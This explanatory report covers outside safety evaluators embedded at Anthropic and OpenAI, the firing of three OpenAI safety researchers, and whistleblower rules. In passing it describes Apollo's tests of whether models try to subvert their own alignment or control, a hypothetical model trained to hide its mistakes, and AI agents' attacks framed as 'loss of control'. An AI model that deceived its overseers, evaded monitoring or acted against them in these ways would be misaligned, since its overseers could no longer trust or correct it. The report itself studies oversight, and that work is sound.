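On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that labs take in outside evaluators permanently and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment. Evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), published two months later. The phrase is somewhat ambiguous, because OpenAI's employees don't all have the same access and some projects are in "tents", which only selected employees can enter.

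Ten days later OpenAI published four areas that it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle was that the lab should have time to fix problems before the findings are published, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers commonly give companies such a delay because attackers could exploit an unfixed flaw. The case for delay is weaker when assessors find that a model in public use deceives people, because the lab may need months to correct that and users would want to know in the meantime.

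That September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that included a commitment to independent evaluation. OpenAI later cited the accord as a reason for its own programme, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. METR may assess the company's safety practices and incidents as well as its models.

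Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers:

| Tier | What evaluators can see | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest, including the biosecurity group SecureBio | What a narrow review requires | Needs Anthropic's permission |
| Middle | More information | Needs no approval |
| Highest | Close to what employees can see | Anthropic can't block it, but may ask for certain removals |

Anthropic has also appointed the consultancy Accenture, but METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest tier.

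The company compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks. Both arrangements involve a desk on site and daily contact, but the comparison leaves out the inspectors' authority. Bank inspectors work for a public body that can demand documents and impose penalties, and the bank can't end the inspection, whereas METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it.

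### OpenAI's four agreements

In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as finding out whether models try to subvert the alignment or control of themselves or their successors. OpenAI and Apollo have turned this into four claims for Apollo to test:

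- training did not reward subversion;
- strong tests do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- reasoning that leads to it would be detectable.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, where it can set its own priorities. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

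Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation. Its six-week pilot starts in early December, and both sides intend to follow it with a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns.

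The table compares these agreements with the earlier arrangements. A dash means that the parties do not appear to have published the detail.

| Evaluators | People and time | Devices | Systems open to them | Talking to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, spring | One, three weeks | — | Part of the monitoring and security systems for agents | — |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, after the Hugging Face break-in | Three, six days on site | — | Material on the incident | — |
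| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Two, three weeks | OpenAI's, on site only | Internal code and documentation | Some technical staff |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six | Anthropic laptops | Tools like those of the risk assessment teams | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six, four months | — | Chosen models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names |
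| METR at OpenAI, November agreement | — | — | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | — |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's, on site | A handful of models, chosen tests, transcripts and safety documents | Researchers who can provide context |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | — | Internal models and signals from training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

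### Is this employee-level access?

In October, METR proposed a useful standard in its plan for assessing unreleased models. Evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. A lab would then not need to give evaluators access to its payroll system or model weights if its own alignment researchers work without them.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic seems to come close, since its researchers have the same tools as a comparable team and can presumably follow up a colleague's remark without first asking management. Most public information about these terms comes from Anthropic's announcement and the coverage of it. METR has not yet published an account of how they worked in practice.

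OpenAI's November agreements do not meet the standard. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It can request more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods, and OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

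The evaluators also can't read OpenAI's internal Slack. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Those conversations matter because a researcher who reads only requested files is unlikely to discover that one is missing, while an employee might mention it in passing.

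If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them. This would probably deter someone who thinks a manager is hiding a problem, though it might not bother someone who wants to explain a technical detail.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken about a project they know only in part. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. However, according to thezvi, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed argue that the overall structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants.

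OpenAI answers that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects these relationships to deepen. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. The published terms support this. Assessors get checkpoints, training data and records of flagged behaviour, which is much more than most testers got in 2025, and some of this material is more useful than Slack for finding out why a model misbehaves.

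But deep access to selected material is different from what Altman promised, because an employee can change direction when something looks odd. thezvi notes that OpenAI linked its programme to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge, and reads this as a retreat. The programme could also be a first step, as OpenAI says, and the planned follow-up with Transluce is some evidence for that. OpenAI will not have kept the promise until it widens the terms of access.

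The limits may also affect what the evaluators can conclude. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported a warning by Nightingale's researchers that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. This is a particular risk for two of Apollo's four claims: that models have never attempted subversion during internal use, and that training did not reward subversion. To show the first, Apollo would need records from all internal use. If it sees only certain models and periods, it can at most conclude that it found no attempts there. The same limit applies to the second. A single clear example would disprove either claim, so narrow access makes reassuring findings harder to support than alarming ones.

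### Who controls what the evaluators publish

An outside evaluator with full access but no right to publish can help the lab fix problems, but can't tell anyone else whether the lab has fixed them. Publication rights have improved since the summer but still vary a good deal.

| Evaluators | Who pays | What the lab can remove or block | Can evaluators discuss removals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR takes no pay for risk assessments | Sensitive information; the public got only a broad summary | No |
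| METR at Anthropic, from October | As above; Anthropic provides laptops and offices | Narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Yes, including whether they were justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI | — | Confidential information, including evidence for a finding, but not because the finding is unfavourable | Yes, including how they affect the conclusions |
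| Transluce at OpenAI | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results about internal-only models | Yes, if they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

In the July–August exercise, OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a summary and could not disclose what OpenAI had removed from it, so readers could not tell whether the summary was complete or heavily cut. By November, OpenAI had agreed that Apollo could explain its limitations publicly, a right Apollo calls "meta-transparency".

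This right has limits. Suppose Apollo finds that training rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, and the proof is in a confidential set of training tasks. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove the tasks because they are secret, though it can't remove the finding just because it is embarrassing. Readers would learn that the evidence exists and that OpenAI withheld it, but they couldn't judge whether Apollo interpreted it correctly. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) raises the same concern about third-party checks.

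Transluce's terms are looser in one respect and stricter in another. "Other non-public information" could cover nearly everything its staff see inside OpenAI, so the effect of the term depends heavily on how often the company uses that power. Transluce also can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, even though access to such models is one of the main reasons to work inside a lab. The full findings, including those the public can't see, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above the company's executives. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee.

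A risk report can have no redactions and still rest on evidence that very few people have seen. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk* (2026) states that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions in the company's February risk report. But that report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had summarised without publishing, and METR did not review whether leaving them out was appropriate.

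### Money and other ties

Payment by the lab is the most familiar threat to an assessor's independence, and two of OpenAI's four evaluators, METR and Transluce, largely avoid it. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although labs give it access to their models and credits for using them, according to METR's *Featured Research*. In August 2026, METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either.

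Both still depend on the labs for access, which outside funding can't buy. If METR published something that OpenAI considered unfair, OpenAI could decline the second assessment. Evaluators know this when they write their first report. A lab could reduce this pressure on them by agreeing to several assessments in advance.

Goodfire has the closest commercial ties. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI was investigating its security breaches. Goodfire's managers preferred to stay independent and sell to several AI developers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of that report.

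A company that hopes to sell to OpenAI, or might reconsider OpenAI's offer, has a reason not to embarrass it. Anthropic also invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, but that is a small sum for a company valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, so the prospect of sales to OpenAI is probably the stronger influence. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer. But its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so thezvi has a point in comparing it to contract work, and the public shouldn't count it as an independent check.

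Apollo has done research with OpenAI before, including tests of a training method meant to stop models from scheming. People who have worked with a lab know where to look and which questions its staff will find hard. They may also be slower to doubt methods they helped develop. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest, which would help most if readers could also see the disclosures.

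### Six people and a whole lab

Six evaluators can read only a fraction of what a lab's models do. Anthropic's review of its cyber tests in July, for example, covered 141,006 runs and found the problem in six. If six evaluators had each read 20 of those runs a day for four months, or about 85 working days, they would have read 10,200 runs, about 7% of the total. Their chance of coming across at least one of the six affected runs would have been about 36%.

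Automated searches can cover all the runs, but the tools may miss what they weren't built to find, as the Hugging Face investigators discovered. A tip from staff, such as an engineer's suggestion to look at the runs from the second week of May, could save the evaluators months. This is another reason to let them talk to people the lab hasn't selected.

Critics also object to the questions OpenAI has chosen. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face break-in as an example, and to survey misalignment broadly. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR is narrower. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, alleging that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". None of the four assessments reviews those incidents or checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

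A small group that spends months on one training run may reach firmer conclusions than one that spends the same time surveying the whole company. The six days on Hugging Face showed the problem with having far more material than time to examine it. Nathan Calvin, who has criticized METR's narrow scope, still considers the four projects reasonable first steps. The arrangement would be stronger if the evaluators chose which run or incident to examine, because a lab could otherwise pass an honest and thorough inspection by offering the part it was least worried about.

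### Secrets, rivals and security

AI companies worry that evaluators who work inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. METR, for example, has staff at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. Evaluators could also reveal information unintentionally. Someone who has seen an expensive training method fail at one lab may find it hard to look interested when another lab proposes it.

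Attackers also target outside organisations. METR said in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. Such an attack can be much worse when a supplier keeps its clients' material on its own systems, as Mercor's breach shows.

Lab-owned devices deal with much of that risk. If an evaluator can open OpenAI's files only on a machine that stays in OpenAI's building, someone who breaks into METR's network won't find them there. OpenAI's protocols also provide for a secure on-site environment and for cool-off periods, which usually limit how soon someone can take related work elsewhere. These periods can apply to individuals, in which case METR could work with both Anthropic and OpenAI by sending different people to each and keeping their files separate.

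Device policies can't erase what evaluators remember, but the same is true of employees who leave for a rival. If 1,000 employees know a secret and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of a leak that year is about 63%. Adding six evaluators who are equally likely to leak raises it by about 0.2 percentage points, and adding six who are each ten times as likely raises it by only about two points.

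The calculation is less favourable for a secret that only 20 people know, where adding the same six evaluators at the higher rate would raise the chance from 2% to about 8%. Labs therefore have a good case for keeping evaluators out of small compartments unrelated to their questions. They have a much weaker case for withholding incident reports and monitoring records, which many employees can already see and which are less useful to a competitor.

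Slack falls somewhere in between. Its channels may contain customer data, personnel matters and legal advice, and OpenAI now also has to consider a lawsuit from California. A lab could give evaluators access only to the channels where staff discuss incidents, monitoring and release decisions. It could also let employees contact evaluators without telling management, and apply the confidentiality rules only to what the evaluators later publish.

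## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

Evaluators inside a lab rely on its employees for information, and an employee who misjudges what they may share can lose their job. OpenAI has dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks at least twice, in April 2024 and around the start of October 2026. Both times, dismissed researchers said that they had shared nothing secret and that the company was punishing them for their warnings.

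### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Aschenbrenner was on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024, the year after Aschenbrenner's memo to board members about Chinese infiltration. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, citing The Information, reported that after an internal investigation the company had accused both of leaking, but that it wasn't clear what they had supposedly leaked.

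Aschenbrenner says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He believes OpenAI used the document as a pretext and fired him for taking his security concerns to the board. OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that those concerns had not led to his dismissal. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, points out that most of the detail comes from Aschenbrenner himself. Both sides could be partly right, since a document that seems harmless to its author may still mention something the company considers secret, such as when it expects to finish a model.

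### What the three researchers did

In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a paper arguing that AI companies should preserve people's ability to read a model's chain of thought. Jasmine Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Wang was a programme manager on OpenAI's safety team and also helped organise support for "pacing", or slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up. In July 2026, more than a thousand lab employees signed an open letter calling for pacing.

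Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a copy of a Wall Street Journal report from around 22 October, gives the fullest account of the months before the dismissals. That summer, staff at several AI companies were discussing new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid them, and Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

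Korbak dealt with outsiders more directly because OpenAI made him the main technical contact when it let METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the agents' messages, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak also argued internally that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to be sure that outside groups couldn't see the company's intellectual property.

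### The leak investigation

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks, the company told staff it was investigating a leak.

OpenAI's security team called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and some other employees, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see their Signal chats with him. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential.

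About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints Korbak's full account, in which he says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building.

The Free Press Journal dates the dismissals to 1 October, the day the Wall Street Journal first reported them. OpenAI had already told its staff by then, so the meetings may have taken place slightly earlier.

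### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to go ahead with embedding outside evaluators, keep its models' reasoning readable, and let its researchers talk openly with outside safety groups. They also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with such groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

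In the letter, the researchers also denied being the source for The Information's article and said they had acted "within the working norms of the time", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from what he shared and kept his managers informed, and that Korbak had believed he was following policy when he talked to evaluators.

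OpenAI replied the next day in a note from its research leaders, which Financial Express reproduces. The company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and agreed that models' reasoning should stay readable, but it would not discuss individual cases further. OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, notes that the company gave no specific reason.

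Private companies often have good reasons not to discuss a dismissal, including the employee's privacy and the risk of a lawsuit. thezvi suggests that OpenAI may also have learned from Aschenbrenner's case. Aschenbrenner says the company told him explicitly which action got him fired, and thezvi thinks this made OpenAI look worse. If so, OpenAI has an incentive to explain less with each dismissal.

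### The disappearing messages

The claim that the researchers used disappearing messages, which are deleted automatically after a set time, comes from the Wall Street Journal's late October report. According to Hindustan Times, security officers saw that "some of the researchers" had turned the feature on for their chats with Greenblatt. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited this as one reason for firing them. A company spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved Signal for these chats, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

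Later accounts are less careful. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* relies on the Journal's report, but its opening says that all three had turned the feature on. A letter from members of Congress, summarised in Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, also makes no exception. Neither adds independent evidence, so the claim still depends on one report, though the answers from both sides support its main point.

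The use of disappearing messages proves little. Korbak calls it a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and it does protect a conversation if someone steals a phone. It also removes the record a lab would use to check what its employee told an outsider. If the chats are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show whether they contained secrets.

### What each side accepts and disputes

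The two sides disagree about most of the important points, but neither disputes that OpenAI fired all three researchers after an internal investigation, that Korbak's job included talking to METR, or that some of the contact with Greenblatt took place on Signal.

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they share secrets? | Never with anyone outside the company | They mishandled sensitive information more than once | OpenAI has not described the information |
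| Did they break the rules? | They followed the norms of the time | The policies were clear | OpenAI does not appear to have published the policies |
| Why did it fire them? | For their safety work and contact with outsiders | For a breach of trust, partly unrelated to their work with evaluators | The three say they got no written explanation |

Even the subject of the supposed leak is uncertain. The Journal described it as the internal design of OpenAI's models. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure. No one has publicly documented that any of the three gave The Information its story.

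Wang's case is different because she says OpenAI fired her over an executive's email. The company had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. By her account, she asked the IT department to remove the access nearly a year before she was fired, but it didn't, and her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own. She says that in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong.

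The evidence on motive is mixed. OpenAI was investigating a real leak and questioned other employees too, and many people who signed the pacing letter still work at the labs. But the three it fired had been unusually active in pressing for readable reasoning, slower development and a fuller outside investigation. A company can also have a genuine complaint about someone's conduct and act on it more readily because that person is a nuisance. Balesni himself wrote that part of him hoped it was only a badly run investigation by people who were paranoid and short of sleep after a difficult summer.

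### Why the boundary has to be in writing

An employee whose job is to inform outside investigators has to disclose things that the company normally keeps private. For example, if an investigator asks how hundreds of agents in supposedly separate tests were able to exchange messages, a useful answer explains how the test machines are connected, which also describes the company's infrastructure. The employee therefore has to risk leaking to avoid obstructing the investigation.

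A written rule would specify which outsiders an employee may talk to, which subjects to avoid and which channels to use. According to the researchers, OpenAI had settled only whom they could talk to. It had authorised Balesni to speak to Greenblatt, and Korbak's role covered talking to people working for METR. Korbak says that when OpenAI fired him, it told him he had dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels".

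If a rule is unwritten, the company can decide what the rule prohibited after it knows what happened. A chat that everyone treated as normal in August may look like a breach in late September, once a news story has embarrassed the company. Employees know this, so it is safer for them to say less than the rule would allow. The resulting investigation may be worse without the investigators noticing, because they can't tell which answers were incomplete.

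OpenAI says that its policies were clear. It could support this by publishing the passage that the three broke, since a rule about which app to use, for example, contains no secrets. The researchers wrote in their letter that the investigation was unprecedented and that the company was developing its internal policies as it went along. This is a point in OpenAI's favour, because no one could have listed every question METR would ask.

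But OpenAI could have appointed someone to answer questions about unclear cases in writing on the same day. It could also have told staff, in one sentence, not to use disappearing messages with evaluators. That would have left a record to protect whichever side is telling the truth. The main rule can be short too, like Anthropic's instruction to share information with METR except in a few categories.

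The approved list in OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo helps the staff on it. The letter asked for a rule for everyone else, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one.

### Are colleagues now afraid to speak?

Korbak said in October that the three had heard from former colleagues who said they were afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. This is the most direct evidence of a chilling effect, but it is second-hand and comes from people in dispute with the company. Wang fears that staff will be too frightened to tell auditors what is really going on. Pamela Mishkin and girish sastry, two former employees quoted by thezvi, were also highly critical, but neither claimed to have seen a change in current staff.

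OpenAI's evidence against a chilling effect is mostly its own assurance that employees argue about safety every day, often very critically, and that many of its researchers work productively with outside groups. thezvi observed that no current employees had commented on the firings. They may have been afraid to, or they may not have known what their colleagues had done.

The three researchers worried, among other things, that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR. That has not happened so far, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. Those evaluators could now provide better evidence by reporting how often staff come to them unprompted, and whether that changes. METR declined to comment on the dismissals, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

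The effect of fear probably depends on how many people know about a problem. Suppose each person who knows of a hazard has a 10% chance of telling an evaluator, and fear cuts this to 2%. If people decide independently, the chance that at least one of 30 speaks falls from 96% to 45%. If only five people know, it falls from 41% to 10%. Frightening staff therefore reduces the chance of disclosure proportionally more at a lab where only a few people know about each project.

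### Responses from lawmakers, the board and the courts

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said on the day of the first report that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers. California law probably wouldn't protect staff who disclose information only to a private safety group, according to a legal researcher Nolan quotes.

On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and asked the company to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. Constantin reports that the lawmakers wanted to know what the three researchers had shared, with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups.

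The letter also says, citing the New York Times, that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives defended the quick pace of testing as necessary to meet release dates. If that is accurate, staff could reach people with the power to act, but the warning didn't change the decision. An employee with that experience has more reason to confide in an outside evaluator.

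No reply to the 29 October letter appears to have become public by early December, and a letter from individual members of Congress can't compel one. OpenAI's board does not appear to have responded publicly to the researchers either, although they addressed their letter to its members. The 9 October reply came from research leaders, who are part of the management the three were complaining about.

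None of the three appears to have sued OpenAI. California attorney general Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November over the attacks by its AI agents. He blames the attacks on an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested that claim. If the case goes ahead, the state could demand internal records of how OpenAI handled safety warnings, and some may bear on the dismissals.

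## Who may report a danger: exit agreements, company policies and law

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Such an agreement can keep people quiet for years after they leave. While people still work at a lab or for one of its suppliers, their protection depends on company policy and whistleblower law, which often treat lab staff and supplier staff differently.

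### The exit agreements and the right to warn

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that OpenAI's exit agreements would have indefinitely barred former employees from criticizing the company, even if they relied only on public facts. For example, a researcher could not have said that a safety report on OpenAI's website was poor.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign an exit agreement. After news coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. But Bullock and Arnold point out that the promise didn't change the law, so any other lab could still propose similar terms.

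In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and said ordinary whistleblower law would not help them much, because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An employee who warned about a legal but dangerous product could therefore lose their job even without the exit agreements.

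A month later, insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before going to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. OpenAI denied this. In its 2025 answers to the Future of Life Institute, it said its confidentiality clauses might limit some public statements but allowed reports to regulators. It also said it used non-disparagement clauses only when both sides agreed not to criticise each other.

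### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

The policy that OpenAI (2024) published that October covered "extended workers" as well as officers and employees. Its main weakness was that it counted an AI safety problem as misconduct only if the problem broke a law or a company policy. If an employee objected that a lawful launch was reckless, OpenAI would treat this as a complaint about a business decision and pass it to the team responsible for the subject, which might have made the decision itself.

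OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its policy explicitly covered credible safety concerns that might not violate any specific policy, but the published text doesn't clearly support that. This is a reason to be cautious about similar answers from labs whose policies outsiders can't check.

In January 2026, OpenAI replaced the three-page policy with a 13-page one (OpenAI, 2026). It covers the extended workforce and "anyone else providing services to OpenAI", which probably includes outside evaluators, although the policy doesn't name them. Safety concerns now include any good-faith worry that a model or product could harm customers, third parties or society.

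Under a footnote in OpenAI's rules on misconduct, people who work for agencies and suppliers should report to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency. The section on safety, however, lets people go to OpenAI's compliance team or its anonymous Integrity Line at any time. A rater who had read only the footnote might take a warning about a model to a team leader at the labelling firm, who may not understand it or may not want to annoy a client.

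OpenAI handles reports of misconduct more formally than safety concerns. After a report of misconduct, an investigator gathers documents and interviews people, and the company promises an update, ordinarily within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Under the policy, this is not a formal investigation. The compliance team can escalate the concern to senior leaders or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. It could also close the matter if it finds that the right managers knew about the danger and accepted it.

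OpenAI's policy lets staff report to any competent government body, including Congress and California's attorney general, without telling the company first. It does not give them the same freedom to report to journalists or private safety groups. In a post about the new version, OpenAI (2026) says current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The policy also lists "using non-approved communication channels" as misconduct but doesn't specify the channels, which matters given the October 2026 dismissals over contact with outsiders on Signal.

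AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, called OpenAI's expanded policy on raising concerns the most comprehensive that any frontier lab has made public (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). It found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, but warned that a company's policy doesn't by itself create a right that courts will enforce. Most US technology companies employ people "at will", which generally lets them dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid.

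### Anthropic and the other labs

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic wrote it for employees and board members, though research partners and evaluation organisations also seem able to use it. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Separate policies, which were not public at the time, covered other misconduct.

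AIWI found the coverage of the extended workforce unclear. Anthropic's transparency hub, updated in July 2026, describes three channels for employees: an emergency system, a forum for general concerns and an anonymous line for reporting breaches of the scaling policy. Suppliers must follow a code of conduct, but Anthropic describes no similar channel for their workers. The roughly 50,000 data workers who have used Anthropic's feedback platforms therefore have no clearly published way to tell the company about a danger.

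Google's code of conduct protects employees and the extended workforce from retaliation, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta's code mentions a whistleblower policy that the public can't read. xAI says its employees may warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, but in the Institute's 2025 survey it said its policy covered only breaches of law. Two labs, apparently Anthropic and Google DeepMind, told the Institute that they also protected contractors, research partners and vendors with access to company systems.

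Even a well-written policy may not make it safe to report internally. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays rewards for tips about financial wrongdoing. About 75% of people in successful cases had reported internally first, compared with 95% of those in documented cases of retaliation. If the 75% held for everyone who reports wrongdoing, people who went to their employer first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who didn't. This is a rough guide at best, because the two figures describe different groups. A higher risk is plausible, though, since employers can hardly punish someone for a report they don't know about.

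### California's two levels of protection

California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of law to the government or to someone with authority over them at work. It doesn't protect contractors, nor employees who warn about something dangerous but legal. In September 2025 the state passed SB 53, a law on frontier AI that partly deals with legal dangers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two levels of protection:

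- **All employees** may report a breach of SB 53. Among other duties, large developers must follow their published safety frameworks and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.
- **Covered employees** may also report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if no one has broken the law.

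The statute defines covered employees as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include unauthorised access to model weights that leads to injury or loss of property, so a broad reading would cover everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition "quite narrow". Employees have to decide whether to speak before the courts settle the question, if they ever do.

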